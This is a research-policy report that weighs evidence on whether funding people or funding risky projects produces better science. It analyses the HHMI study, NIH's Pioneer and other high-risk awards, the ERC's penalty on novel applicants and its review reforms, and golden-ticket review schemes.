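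| Average number of papers, HHMI investigators relative to prizewinners | Before appointment | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5% by citations | 1.76 times | 2.05 times |
| Top 1% by citations | 2.28 times | 2.65 times |

The ratios in the last column are close to "twice" and "three times", but much of the gap existed before HHMI appointed any of these scientists. The later figures appear to be career totals that include the early papers, so they understate how much the gap grew after the appointments. They are still a poor measure of what HHMI added.

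The gap between the HHMI investigators and the MERIT winners was much smaller. MIT News reports that HHMI investigators produced about as many top-5% papers as the MERIT winners and 50% more top-1% papers. The gap may be smaller because the MERIT winners were stronger scientists than the prizewinners, which would suggest that selection explains part of the main result. But the MERIT award also gives scientists more time before their next renewal, so Manso's theory also predicts a smaller gap.

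### Did HHMI pick people who were about to succeed?

The statistical adjustments can account only for differences that the researchers recorded, and HHMI's judges knew more than that. They looked for scientists who had produced a major paper without their former mentor and could manage a laboratory, and they interviewed candidates late in the selection process. Ricón argues that two scientists with the same publication counts could look very different to someone who had read their papers and met them.

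Ricón compares the problem to choosing investment managers by their last five years of returns. Some managers with excellent records are skilled and others were lucky, and the lucky ones will usually do worse over the next five years. If HHMI could recognise the skilled scientists but the statistical model was based only on their records, the controls would fall behind even if HHMI's support had no effect. Ricón points out that the controls' output of top papers did decline, which the study does not explain.

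The features that the researchers recorded explained only 16% of the variation in who won an appointment. Ricón treats this as a weakness, and it may be, but it makes the comparison unfair only if the judges' unrecorded impressions predicted later success. If HHMI had chosen almost arbitrarily among equally good candidates, the unexplained variation would be luck, and the comparison would be fairer.

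Azoulay and colleagues reply that HHMI investigators and controls had been similar in the novelty of their topics and the range of journals that cited them, so HHMI had not obviously chosen people who were already more exploratory. They add that similar judges, and sometimes the same ones, awarded the early-career prizes. Candidates for HHMI also needed a nomination from their university, and each university had few places, so adventurous scientists could not put themselves forward. Ricón doubts that this last point helps much, because universities would nominate the sort of scientist they thought HHMI wanted.

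The delay of four or five years is evidence against the objection that HHMI picked people whose big results were nearly finished, because the gap should then have opened soon after their appointment. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that HHMI picked people with more long-term talent, since their advantage might also take years to show.

Ricón also finds a 96% effect suspiciously large. The estimate comes from combining the weighting with difference-in-differences, and he says the researchers acknowledge that this method is more prone to bias from trends that began before the appointments. Their simpler difference-in-differences estimate was 43%. If the terms of the award caused it, that would still be an impressive effect for a change in how funders treat scientists.

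A few people could also affect an estimate based on 73 scientists. From the figures Ricón reports, the average HHMI investigator had about 21 top-1% papers by the end of the study, but one had 144, about 9% of the group's total. No control had more than 38, even though the control group was more than five times as large. It is hard to find a good match for a scientist with 144 such papers.

### Could money or prestige explain the difference?

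An HHMI appointment brings more money than the average NIH R01 grant, as well as more freedom. Ricón estimates its value at roughly $1 million a year. In 2012, Azoulay and colleagues put the average R01 at $1.7 million over three to five years, or about $340,000 to $570,000 a year.

HHMI's money apparently replaced some of the investigators' NIH funding. Before their appointments, they had received 1.35 times as much NIH funding as the prizewinners, but by the end of the study they had received only 0.82 times as much. The investigators probably still had more money overall than the prizewinners, and the study has no group that received as much money without the freedom. Their extra hits could therefore come from a larger staff or better equipment.

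Prestige might also add citations, if scientists cite a paper partly because its author is famous. Azoulay and other researchers tested this by examining papers that HHMI investigators had published before their appointment. The appointment could not have improved those papers, so any sudden rise in citations would have to come from the scientist's new status. They found only a small rise that soon faded. It was larger when a paper's quality was uncertain or the scientist had been less well known. Prestige is therefore unlikely to explain most of the extra hit papers.

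However, a famous laboratory can also attract better people. MIT News reports that HHMI investigators trained an average of 1.13 scientists who later won early-career prizes, compared with 0.24 for the control group of prizewinning scientists. Azoulay and colleagues think talented students and postdocs with a taste for exploration may have sought out HHMI laboratories. If so, some of the extra hits came from young scientists who would have done good work elsewhere, and science as a whole would gain less from this than HHMI's laboratories.

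### Would it work for more scientists?

Even if HHMI's terms caused the whole difference, NIH might not get the same result by copying them. HHMI supported about 250 investigators when Ricón wrote, while NIH had about 27,000 active R01s in 2012. Azoulay and colleagues warn that less exceptional scientists might not respond the same way, and that nobody knows what a larger program would cost.

The effect could also be bigger for scientists outside the elite. Someone who might win an HHMI appointment usually has other ways to pay for an unusual experiment, while an ordinary scientist with one R01 may have none, so secure funding would make more difference to the ordinary scientist. But funders would have to give that security to many people whose ideas are less likely to work, and the two-period example shows that tolerating failure can then waste money.

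Choosing people also means judging them, which is slow and can be unfair. Ricón quotes advice from Warren Weaver, who led the Rockefeller Foundation's natural science programme for over 20 years. Weaver wanted his staff to visit scientists in their laboratories and homes, and to collect confidential opinions about younger ones over many years. He described a leading expert on the genetics of oak trees who had no job because he did not bathe and swore at everyone. A funder that relies on such knowledge may spot talent that doesn't show in a publication list, but it can also reject a good scientist for being unpleasant.

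NIH also faces political limits that a private charity does not. It has to spread money across many universities, and Azoulay and colleagues note that it can defend a choice of projects to Congress more easily than a choice of individuals. Azoulay told MIT News that the study did not mean NIH should turn itself into HHMI. Incremental work also has value, and he called the right mix of incremental and breakthrough work an open question.

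NIH has nevertheless tried several forms of people-based funding. Its general medical sciences institute, NIGMS, offers the Maximizing Investigators' Research Award (MIRA), which supports a scientist's overall programme of research within the institute's field instead of one project. MIRA is open to many more scientists than HHMI funding, so it is closer to what NIH could do on a large scale. Scientists can follow a new question without writing a new proposal, but the award usually lasts five years, which is not much longer than a long R01.

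A simple comparison between MIRA and R01 holders would have the same selection problem as the HHMI study. First-time winners of NIH's R35 grants, which include MIRA, tend to be younger than first-time winners of ordinary R01s. If MIRA holders later published more novel work, their age might be part of the reason.

Other NIH awards share only some of HHMI's terms. A MERIT award gives an investigator more time, but NIH chooses the winners by their scores on a conventional project proposal and grants the extension only once. The Pioneer Award goes to people with bold plans but is not renewable. Holders of either award soon have to compete for an ordinary R01. NIH seems to penalise risk when it renews R01s, so a scientist who expects that review has reason to be careful well before it.

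About 10% of NIH's budget goes to scientists in its own laboratories, who have long-term support and considerable freedom. Their record is hard to use as a test of funding people instead of projects, partly because Azoulay and colleagues found it hard to tell how NIH divides this money. Critics have also complained that rigid federal pay scales kept the laboratories from hiring and keeping the best people, so a disappointing record would not show that long-term funding fails.

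Canada tried people-based funding on a larger scale. Its national health research agency created seven-year Foundation Grants, which cost about $100 million a year, roughly a sixth of its budget. The agency decided to end them because the money had been spread unevenly across institutions, research areas and genders. In 2020, Ricón looked for an analysis of whether the grants had led to better science and found none.

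Azoulay and colleagues proposed a grant for exploration with HHMI's main features. It would last ten years, with a review after five, and be renewable. Reviewers would give more weight to boldness and less to preliminary results. They also wanted NIH to test its reforms in randomly chosen review panels while the other panels carried on as usual. If NIH tested the ten-year grant this way, chance would decide which applicants could compete for it. Researchers could then compare all the applicants in each group, including those who won nothing, so NIH's skill at picking winners would no longer distort the result.

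## Have NIH's high-risk programmes funded riskier or better research?

NIH has run the Pioneer Award, a separate programme for bold research, since 2004. According to NIH's *Pioneer Comparison Evaluations*, scientists had complained that R01 reviewers limited risk-taking by asking for detailed plans and preliminary data. In the main evaluation, experts rated the award winners' best papers as more innovative and more important than those of similar R01 holders. But the winners had about twice as much grant money, which may partly explain the higher ratings. The ratings also do not show how often the winners' projects failed, so it is unclear whether the programme funded riskier research.

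### What do the four awards offer?

The High-Risk, High-Reward Research programme makes four kinds of award, each lasting up to five years. The table shows the terms for awards that start in 2027. Direct costs are the money for the research itself, before NIH adds the university's overheads.

| Award | Who can apply | What NIH emphasises | Direct costs per year | Planned awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
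| Pioneer | One scientist at any career stage | Past innovation, the importance of the idea and a new direction | $700,000 | 7 |
| New Innovator | Early-stage investigators | Creativity, innovative methods and potential impact | Up to $475,000 | 30 |
| Transformative Research | Individuals or teams at any career stage | The significance and originality of the project | No fixed limit | 7 |
| Early Independence | Scientists just finishing a doctorate or clinical training | The scientist's record and the university's support | Up to $350,000 | 10 |

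The Pioneer Award is the closest of the four to people-based funding. Applicants write an essay instead of a detailed plan, and three referees describe their creativity. NIH (2026) requires the research to differ substantially from the applicant's current work, and winners must spend most of their research time on it for the first three years. They can change course. Because the award cannot be renewed, NIH asks for less of their time in the last two years so that they can move to other funding.

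The New Innovator Award is for scientists who may lack the preliminary data to compete for an R01 (NIH, 2026). The Early Independence Award lets scientists start a research group without first doing postdoctoral training. Each institution may submit only two applications for it and must guarantee each applicant an independent post (NIH, 2026).

The Transformative Research Award is a project grant. NIH (2026) asks applicants to argue from the logic of their idea instead of preliminary data, but it also asks for results with the potential for "transformative impact" within the award's five years. Karikó would have struggled to promise this, because her work on mRNA took far longer to succeed.

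Preliminary data can still help an applicant. NIH lets New Innovator applicants include them, and reviewers evaluate any that Transformative Research applicants supply. The Pioneer Award's review criteria also include some of the R01's questions. Reviewers must consider whether the methods suit the project's "specific aims", although NIH tells applicants not to submit a page of aims.

The programme is small. In 2024, NIH made 67 awards worth over $207 million, or about $3.1 million each, which presumably covers all five years of an award. If NIH committed that much every year, the programme would take about 0.5% of its annual budget of more than $40 billion. NIH made 85 awards in 2023, and the drop came from the New Innovator Award, which went from 58 winners to 40.

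For fiscal year 2026, NIH's *Concept Clearance of Common Fund High-Risk, High-Reward Research Program NOFOs* (2025) planned 54 new awards for about $60 million, with more possible if individual institutes contributed. The plans for 2027 also add up to 54 awards, but for about $45 million. The lower total may not be a real cut, because NIH has paid for several years of some awards at once. Applications for the 2027 awards closed in August and September 2026.

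Competition for NIH's high-risk awards can be severe. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, learned from NIH that the Transformative Research Award had been receiving about 150–300 proposals a year and funding 8–12, which implies a success rate of roughly 3–8%.

### How did Pioneer Award winners compare with other scientists?

NIH hired the Science and Technology Policy Institute (STPI), a research centre that advises the US government, to evaluate the Pioneer Award. *An Outcome Evaluation of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Director's Pioneer Award* (Lal, Wilson and colleagues, 2012) covers the 35 scientists who won it in 2004–2006. Anderson, who ran the NIH division responsible for the programme, summarised the results for the agency in *Evaluation of the NIH Director's Pioneer Award Program‐DP1* (2013).

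STPI compared the Pioneers with 35 R01 holders in similar fields, career stages and institutions, and with 39 scientists whom HHMI had chosen in 2005. The evaluators counted papers and citations, and 94 experts wrote more than 1,500 reviews of up to five of each scientist's best papers. Experts could call a paper highly innovative if it went against prevailing wisdom, relied on unproven or extraordinarily difficult techniques, or combined disciplines in a unique way. The evaluators hid the funding source named in each paper's acknowledgements.

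| Measure | Pioneers compared with matched R01 holders | Pioneers compared with HHMI investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' ratings of impact and innovativeness | Higher | No clear difference |
| Papers that came from the grant | More per grant, about the same per dollar | Not compared |
| All papers published after the award | No clear difference | Fewer, but about the same per dollar |
| Citations to all those papers | No clear difference | Fewer, but about the same per dollar |
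| Standing of the journals | Higher | Lower |

The experts' ratings are the best evidence that the Pioneer Award supported unusual work. They rated the Pioneers' research higher than the R01 holders' for both impact and innovativeness, and the differences were statistically significant. Pioneer Awards also produced more papers per grant than R01s, but when STPI counted everything the scientists published, the Pioneers had no clear lead. The higher number of papers per grant may be partly because a larger grant pays for more of a scientist's work.

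### How much could money and selection explain?

Each Pioneer Award was then worth $500,000 a year, or $2.5 million in total. The matched R01s together cost about half as much as the 35 Pioneer Awards, so the experts were comparing the best papers from grants of very different sizes.

That favours the larger grants even if their papers are of the same average quality. Suppose one grant produces 20 papers and another produces 10, and each paper's quality is drawn at random from the same distribution. The five best papers from the larger grant would average around the 86th percentile, and the five best from the smaller one around the 73rd. An expert who read only those papers would probably think that the scientist with the larger grant did better work.

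NIH could have funded two or three R01s for the cost of each Pioneer Award. STPI drew 30 random sets of R01s, each matching the $87.5 million cost of the 35 Pioneer Awards, and the sets averaged about 85 grants. A Pioneer's five best papers could be better than one R01 holder's and still be worth less than the combined work of two or three R01 holders.

Selection could also explain part of the difference, as in the HHMI study. STPI matched the scientists on their backgrounds, but the Pioneer panels also had essays, letters and interviews with the finalists to judge by. STPI studied finalists who did not win, too, and they are a better comparison group because they had impressed the same reviewers. But Anderson's summary of the expert ratings compares the winners only with R01 holders and HHMI investigators, so it does not show whether the winners' papers were more innovative than those of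 the other finalists.

Anderson suggested that larger budgets or features of the award, such as its flexibility, might explain the differences from the matched R01s. He still concluded that the evaluation "compels us to continue" supporting the programme, which is a stronger conclusion than the results justify. The results are consistent with a good programme, but also with one that gave more money to people who were already unusually creative.

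The comparison with HHMI is more encouraging. Experts saw no clear difference in innovativeness between the best papers of Pioneers and HHMI investigators, even though HHMI investigators had more money and could expect reappointment, while Pioneers could not renew their awards. These similar ratings do not rule out an effect of job security. The Pioneer Award required a new research direction and HHMI did not, so the two programmes may have encouraged innovation in different ways.

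### Were the projects riskier?

The expert ratings are better evidence of novelty than of risk. A paper that uses an unproven technique may well come from a project that could have failed, but the experts saw only papers from projects that had produced something. A Pioneer whose main idea failed could still submit five good papers on something else. To tell whether the award supported riskier projects, the evaluators would have needed to know how many of the original ideas worked.

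Riskier research should also produce a wider spread of results. Anderson reports that the Pioneers had a longer "tail" of highly cited papers than the matched R01 holders. But the two citation distributions were not statistically distinguishable, and a few hits among 35 scientists could easily be luck.

The programme's rules reduce the risk of an award that produces nothing. NIH's *ACD High-Risk, High-Reward Working Group Update* (2019) explains that NIH offsets the risk by giving weight to past accomplishments and letting scientists change course. Letting them change course is sensible, since a scientist who abandons a bad idea after a year still has four years to do something useful. These rules also mean that a low failure rate among the awards would not prove the original ideas were safe.

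The Transformative Research Award has been hard to evaluate for other reasons. STPI (2021) suggested that NIH define "transformative" more specifically in its calls and review criteria, which might make it easier to detect differences between groups of winners. STPI tracked each award's results only until a year after the project ended, and warned that this might be too early to judge the award's impact. A short follow-up period tends to favour quick successes, which may not be the most important ones.

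### Who applies and who wins?

NIH's ACD Working Group on High-Risk, High-Reward Programs advised the NIH director on the four awards. In June 2019, NIH said the group had reviewed the programme's effectiveness, the participation of women and underrepresented groups, and the range of scientific topics and institutions (NIH, 2019). Its recommendations included expanding the programme.

Most of the group's advice concerned diversity, according to NIH's *Office of Strategic Coordination Response to the ACD HRHR WG Recommendations* (2019). The group asked NIH to reach out to more potential applicants, act against bias in review, and consider the spread of institutions when choosing whom to fund. These measures address different problems. Outreach may help if few scientists at smaller universities apply, but it will not help much if reviewers then prefer applicants from famous ones.

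Judging people makes the second problem harder to avoid. A scientist at a wealthy university has had more chances to build the record of innovation that the Pioneer Award rewards, and reviewers may also be impressed by the university itself. The Transformative Research Award is easier to protect from this because it focuses on the project, and NIH used to anonymise the applications. NIH decided in 2025 to stop anonymising them, arguing that its new review framework already gives less weight to the investigator and institution. But reviewers who know an applicant's name may still be influenced by it.

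### What happened when another funder read the rejected proposals?

In 2016 Open Philanthropy invited unsuccessful applicants for NIH's Transformative Research Award to send it their proposals. NIH told the applicants about the offer, and more than half accepted (Youngs 2017, *Our 'Second Chance' Program for NIH Transformative Research Applicants*). Open Philanthropy received 120 proposals in three weeks and made four grants, worth $10.8 million in total.

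Open Philanthropy funded four of 120 proposals that NIH had turned down for its 2016 Transformative Research Award, at an average of $2.7 million each. According to its *Scientific Research Grants from the 2016 NIH Transformative Research Award RFP*, it wanted partly to find good projects and partly to test whether funders in general give too little to high-risk, high-reward research. The grants show that another funder could find projects it thought worth supporting among those NIH had rejected. They are weak evidence of a general shortage of money for such research, because Open Philanthropy did not fund the other 116 proposals.

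Some of those 116 may have been bold but unlikely to work, and others may not have suited the funder's priorities, so we also can't conclude that they were timid. NIH had already taken the proposals it liked best, so the remaining ones were probably weaker on average. The applicants had also written for an NIH panel, and if they had toned down their ideas to please it, Open Philanthropy would have seen the cautious versions.

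There is better evidence that NIH's programme lacked money for proposals its reviewers liked. NIH told Open Philanthropy that reviewers had considered more Transformative Research proposals worthy of support than it funded. STPI reports that NIH made 115 New Innovator Awards in 2007–2009, while another 120 early-career applicants scored well without winning. NIH could have doubled the number of awards by funding these applicants too, although their projects might have been slightly less promising.

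### Does a separate programme change the main system or excuse it?

A small programme can be useful for testing new rules. NIH has used this one to try different kinds of application and review, and some of its ideas resemble later changes elsewhere. In 2019 NIH was developing an R01 award for early-stage investigators whose applications contained no preliminary data, much like the New Innovator Award. Such a change is easier to propose when NIH has already run competitions without requiring those data. A separate programme also sends bold proposals to reviewers who are told to look for originality, which may work better than asking every R01 panel to change its habits.

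The opposite worry is that a special programme lets reviewers of other grants stay cautious. NIH describes high-risk research as unlikely to do well in traditional review, and asks Pioneer applicants why their work would not suit a traditional grant. An R01 reviewer could reasonably infer that bold proposals belong elsewhere. If reviewers became even slightly harsher on bold R01 proposals as a result, the loss could outweigh what a few dozen special awards add. In fiscal year 2026, for example, NIH funded 1,648 early-stage investigators but planned only 26 New Innovator Awards.

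The awards also do little to change scientists' longer-term incentives. Pioneers have to compete for ordinary grants again after five years, and most scientists never get even that much freedom. With a 3–8% chance of winning, scientists have little reason to plan their careers around a bold idea.

The evidence so far supports a limited version of this criticism. Azoulay and Greenblatt found that risky R01s were renewed less often in data that run to 2015, more than a decade after the first Pioneer Awards, so the special programme had evidently not solved the problem. But their main estimates combine 35 years of grants and cannot show whether R01 panels became more or less cautious after the programme began.

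## Has the European Research Council funded high-risk research?

When the European Union founded the European Research Council (ERC) in 2007, it encouraged high-risk research in all ERC grants rather than only in a small special programme like NIH's. Scientists who later assessed completed ERC projects rated about 65% of them as high-risk. But in its early years the ERC was less likely to fund applicants who had published very novel papers than applicants with otherwise similar records.

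### What does the ERC fund, and how does it choose?

The ERC supports research in every field, including the humanities, on topics that applicants choose. A Scientific Council of senior researchers designs its grants and sets its rules. Veugelers and colleagues quote the ERC's founding mission, which made scientific excellence the only criterion but especially encouraged "high risk/high gain pioneering proposals". Between 2007 and 2013, the ERC had about €7.7 billion to spend and funded about 4,400 of some 43,000 applications.

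Its main grants last up to five years. ERR News' *Estonia mulls additional support as competition for EU research grants intensifies* and the University of South Bohemia's *The ERC has published the 2027 Work Programme* describe the wider eligibility rules for the 2027 calls:

| Grant | Years since PhD, original rule | Years since PhD, 2027 calls | Usual maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting | 2–7 | 0–10 | €1.5 million |
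| Consolidator | 7–12 | 5–15 | €2 million |
| Advanced | Established scientists with a strong ten-year record | – | €2.5 million |

The ERC has also added Plus Grants for especially ambitious ideas. News.at's *Neue ERC-Förderschiene "Plus Grant" gestartet* reports a budget of €210 million for about 30 grants, or roughly €7 million each.

An ERC grant falls between a project grant and people-based funding. Applicants propose a specific project, but panels also judge the applicant, and winners have a lot of freedom in how they do the work. Unlike HHMI investigators, they can't renew the grant. Under the 2027 rules, a scientist can win only one Starting Grant and one Consolidator Grant in a career, so someone whose first project fails has to persuade a new panel to award a different grant.

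In 2007–13 the ERC had 25 panels, each covering a group of disciplines, with 12 to 16 members and a chair. The panels selected proposals in two steps. In the first, members read a short version of each proposal and the applicant's CV, and let a little over 20% through. In the second, outside specialists, usually five to eight, reviewed the full proposal. The panel also interviewed the early-career applicants, and it funded about half of those who reached the second step. Members usually discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus.

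### Were scientists with novel records less likely to win?

Veugelers, who had served on the Scientific Council, and her colleagues released their study as a working paper in 2022 and later published it as Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2025), *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research*. They changed "risky" in the working paper's title to "novel", which better describes what they measured.

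The data cover 10,036 applications from 2007 to 2013, including all the successful ones and a large sample of the rest. This is a major advantage over the NIH renewal study, which had no information on rejected proposals. The researchers used the measure of novelty based on new journal pairs, and counted an applicant as having a novel record if at least one of the applicant's papers from the previous five years ranked in the top 1% for novelty in its field and year. About 14% of applicants had such a paper.

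The ERC's mandate apparently did not attract unusually adventurous scientists. Of the papers applicants had published in those five years, 1.01% were in the top 1% for novelty, almost exactly the world average, but 3.7% were in the top 1% for citations.

Applicants with novel records had about the same overall success rate as everyone else. The penalty appeared only after the researchers adjusted for other differences, including citations. In their sample, about 38% of applicants with a novel record also had a top-1% cited paper, compared with about 25% of the others, and panels strongly favoured highly cited scientists. The novel applicants should therefore have succeeded more often than average.

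The researchers report the penalty as coefficients from a statistical model. The table converts these into chances of winning, assuming a 10% chance for an applicant with neither kind of paper:

| | No highly novel paper | At least one highly novel paper |
|---|---|---|
| No top-cited paper | 10% | 7% |
| At least one top-cited paper | 20% | 15% |

A record of novel work reduced an applicant's chances by about a quarter to a third. Citations mattered more, since an applicant with a novel record and a top-cited paper still did better than a conventional applicant without a top-cited paper.

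The penalty shrank when the researchers defined novelty more loosely, as the top 5% of papers instead of the top 1%. This fits the results of the medical-school experiment.

The evidence that the penalty depends on career stage is weaker than the working paper suggests. The paper reports a larger penalty for early-career applicants, a group that combines Starting and Consolidator Grants because the ERC separated the two only in 2013. But with the same conversion, a novel record would reduce a 10% chance to 6.8% for early-career applicants and 7.3% for Advanced Grant applicants, and the margins of error are much larger than that difference. According to the published abstract, the penalty was also larger at less prestigious host institutions.

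### What happened to novelty after an award?

Veugelers and colleagues also compared how the work of winners and unsuccessful applicants changed over the five years after they applied. Winning had no clear effect on whether a scientist published a highly novel paper, either across all career stages or for Advanced Grants alone.

Early-career winners became more likely to publish highly novel work, relative to applicants whom panels had rejected at the second step. About 60% of this difference, on the scale of the statistical model, arose because the rejected applicants' work became less novel. The researchers cautiously suggest that these applicants had learned that novelty isn't rewarded. They may also have lacked the money for unusual projects, and their decline was only marginally statistically significant. The effect of winning disappeared under the looser definition of novelty, so the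 finding is not very secure.

The grants had no clear effect on whether scientists published top-cited papers. But HHMI investigators pulled ahead only after four or five years, so the ERC study may have stopped too early to find a similar effect.

### How well does a past record represent a proposal?

The researchers could not read the proposals or the panels' scores, so they had to assume that scientists with novel papers tend to propose novel projects. This is plausible on average but could be wrong for many applicants. The average applicant had published 18 papers in five years, and one novel paper was enough for the whole record to count as novel. A co-author might have been responsible for that paper's unusual references. A scientist with a conventional record might also be applying to the ERC because she has a new idea that is too unconventional for her national funder.

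Panels could also have rejected novel scientists because they were hurried and relied on citations and journal names, rather than because they disliked novelty. Earlier work by the same researchers found that novel papers take longer to attract citations and tend to appear in less prestigious journals, so these measures would underrate novel scientists. Science|Business, a research-policy news outlet, reports that, according to the study, overloaded panels searched online for applicants' citation figures.

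Maria Leptin, the ERC's president, offered another explanation in Science|Business when she replied to the study. Proposals that span several fields need more than one panel to judge them, and the ERC has long known that they do slightly worse. Scientists who cite unusual combinations of journals are probably more likely to write such proposals. If Leptin is right, part of the penalty comes from how the ERC divides science into panels.

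The pattern is not unique to the ERC, since *Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?* found it in a Swiss programme.

### How do panel members handle risk?

Interviews offer a more direct view of the panels, although they can't show how often applicants were denied grants because their proposals were risky. Terttu Luukkonen interviewed ERC panel members and chairs for *Conservatism and risk-taking in peer review* (2012). She concluded, as quoted by Veugelers and colleagues, that "the peer review process in some ways constrains the promotion of truly innovative research", despite the ERC's aims. A 2014 interview study by Laudel and Gläser was more favourable, concluding that the ERC makes excellent research possible. These conclusions are compatible, since a grant can give scientists more freedom in their research even if the selection process is cautious.

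The ERC reminded panels of its high-risk mission at the start of their meetings, but let them decide how to select proposals. One panel member told an interviewer, "Don't be fooled by the ERC adage", and advised applicants not to forget feasibility. Large, long grants are supposed to give scientists room to fail, but Leptin mentions in a reply that some panel members consider the ERC's grants too large to risk failure.

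### What did the ERC's own assessments find?

The European Research Council (ERC) asks scientists to judge a random sample of its completed projects. Its latest report on these ratings, *The ERC pioneering years* (2024), covers about 40% of the completed projects from the 2007–13 programme. The raters classed 20% of these as scientific breakthroughs, meaning work that deeply changed existing ideas or opened a new line of research, and another 58% as major advances.

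The Scientific Council appointed the raters, who worked in 25 panels of three or four. None of them had helped to prepare or evaluate the projects in the sample. But in the 2017 round, according to the European Research Council, two or three members of each panel had previously served on an ERC selection panel. Such people are well qualified to judge the science, but they may also want to believe that the ERC chooses well.

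The ERC funded every project in the sample, so the assessment can't show whether ERC grants produced more breakthroughs than another funder's grants did, or than the rejected applicants would have. STPI's evaluation of the Pioneer Award was more informative here because its experts also rated papers by other scientists.

The raters identified about 65% of the projects as high-risk, high-gain, and these were more likely to be breakthroughs. But they judged the projects after the results were in. A project that overturned a theory may look riskier in hindsight than an equally uncertain one that found nothing, which would exaggerate the link between risk and success.

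In the European Research Council's *Qualitative evaluation of completed ERC projects*, raters judged that only 3.5% of the projects they assessed in 2015, and 0.9% in a later round, had made no appreciable scientific contribution. These low rates suggest that "high-risk" here rarely meant a serious chance of ending up with nothing, although, as with the Pioneer Award, they don't prove that the original ideas were safe.

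The raters also advised applicants to test their critical hypothesis early where possible and to include contingency plans. This advice is sensible for someone who already has a grant, but if panels expect applicants to have tested the hypothesis before applying, it becomes another demand for preliminary data.

### How can the grants be excellent if panels penalise novelty?

The ERC has more good applicants than it can fund. In the 2024 assessment, Leptin writes that the ERC could fund twice as much excellent research without lowering its standards. If so, panels could reject many scientists who do novel work and still award every grant to an excellent applicant.

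Suppose 200 excellent scientists compete for 100 grants, and 40 of them have novel records while the rest have conventional ones. Panels that ignored novelty would fund about 20 of the 40. Panels that cut novel applicants' chances by 30% would fund 14 and give the other six grants to conventional scientists. Suppose also that a novel scientist has a 30% chance of a breakthrough and a conventional one has a 20% chance. The scientists funded by the fair panels would make 22 breakthroughs on average, and those funded by the biased panels would make 21.4.

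No assessment of completed projects could detect such a small difference, so the ERC's high ratings are weak evidence against a novelty penalty. The same arithmetic suggests that the penalty may do science little harm, unless novel scientists are much more likely to make breakthroughs or the penalty discourages others from trying.

### Has the ERC changed how it chooses?

The study's data end in 2013, and the ERC has since given more weight to the project. According to Times Higher Education's *ERC evaluation overhaul focuses on proposals over track record* (2022), panels had weighted the project and the applicant's achievements equally in the preliminary evaluation, but from 2024 the project would count three times as much. According to Leptin's slides on the new procedure, panels no longer give the applicant a numerical score. Applicants now list up to ten achievements and can explain why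 each one matters.

These changes should help scientists whose novel papers have not yet attracted citations. They may not remove the whole penalty, because Veugelers and colleagues also found one at the second step, when panels focused more on the full proposal.

The ERC has also stopped using "high-risk, high-gain" to describe what it wants, and now prefers "ambitious" and "creative and original". In *Evaluation of research proposals*, Leptin (2024) argues that a scientist whose early results show that an exciting approach will probably work can do ground-breaking research at fairly low risk. The new wording separates novelty from risk more clearly, but gives panels less explicit encouragement to accept a project that will probably fail. However, Leptin says in a reply to the study that panels no longer consider feasibility at the first step, because the Scientific Council found that considering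 it then worked against high-risk projects.

Rising demand may undo some of this. The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* reports 7,710 proposals for the 2027 Starting Grants. The ERC expects to fund about one in 20 of them, down from about one in 11 the previous year. Mari Moora, a former panel member, told ERR News that many of the applications she had recently reviewed seemed to be AI-generated and lacked original ideas. A good proposal's chances may therefore have fallen much less than the overall rate.

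But panels still have to identify the high-risk proposals. Some panels now receive more than 250 proposals, compared with 50 to 150 in the past, according to Times Higher Education's *If the ERC is the victim of its own success*. Since 2024, each panel has been able to send at most 44 to the second step, according to EU-Büro's *Expected adaptations in the ERC Work Programme 2024*. A panel with 250 proposals must therefore reject more than 80% of them at the first step, and applicants with low scores have to wait before they can apply again.

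## Would golden tickets, lotteries or programme officers choose better?

A funder with more good proposals than money can depart from its panels' rankings by letting each reviewer save one proposal from rejection, drawing lots among the good proposals, or leaving the choice to its own staff. There is little evidence that any of these methods finds more breakthroughs than ranking proposals by average score. Drawing lots among proposals close to the cut-off at least has little downside. The results of staff discretion probably depend on who the staff are and who supervises them.

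### How does a golden ticket work?

A golden ticket lets one reviewer advance a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. It is meant to stop a few critics from blocking an idea that another reviewer thinks is exceptional. The Villum Foundation, a Danish charity, argues that panels that decide by consensus may exclude breakthrough ideas because they seem "unripe, too risky and even naive" at first.

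Since 2017, the foundation has given each reviewer in its Villum Experiment programme one golden ticket per round, which funds an application of the reviewer's choice whatever scores the others give it. Aarhus University's *A study of the influence of blind peer review* explains that reviewers assess the proposals independently and do not know who the applicants are. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* (Recio-Saucedo, Crane and colleagues, 2022) reports that 31% of the grants in one round came from golden tickets. That figure may overstate the tickets' effect, because reviewers can't tell which proposals the others like and may use a ticket on one that would have won anyway.

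A funder can avoid this waste by letting reviewers use their tickets after a panel discussion, but a reviewer who has just heard everyone else criticise a proposal may be reluctant to back it, as Feliciani (2026) points out in *Wildcard in the review panel*. Reviewers could also use tickets to favour their pet subjects, so he suggests asking for a written justification.

Reviewers with golden tickets would often have a proposal to rescue. Wang cites votes on 239 proposals that the Swiss National Science Foundation rejected. At least one reviewer had voted above the funding line for 53 of them (22%).

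It is much less clear that the rescued projects turn out well. Wang, Bloch and colleagues' 2026 study of the Villum Experiment used interviews and surveys to examine how grant holders perceived risk. An earlier study, described in Aarhus University's *Experiential affordances of research grant conditions*, interviewed 24 of them. Grant holders can explain whether the money let them try something risky, but interviews with them cannot show whether another way of choosing would have produced better science. The programme also combines golden tickets with anonymous applications and independent scoring, so it would be hard to credit the tickets alone for a good result. Feliciani warns that tickets change so few awards that a funder would need many years to collect enough cases for a statistical test.

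The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most fields of science outside medicine, has been slower to try golden tickets. Its technology directorate described a golden ticket in 2023, but as of October 2025 Feliciani knew of no public report on its progress. NSF's fiscal year 2027 budget request proposes golden ticket trials across the agency.

### Do lone supporters spot work that the average misses?

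Wang tested the reasoning behind golden tickets on papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations, a computer-science conference that publishes reviewers' scores even for rejected papers. The study covers 10,625 rejected papers from 2017 to 2024, although the main analysis leaves out 2020, when the conference used a different scale. Wang compared several rules for choosing which rejected papers the conference should have accepted if it had had a few more places.

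An invented example shows how the rules differ. Suppose three reviewers score three rejected papers out of 10:

| Scores | Average | Highest score | Gap between the top two | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 8, 3, 3 | 4.7 | 8 | 5 | 8.3 |
| 6, 6, 1 | 4.3 | 6 | 0 | 8.3 |

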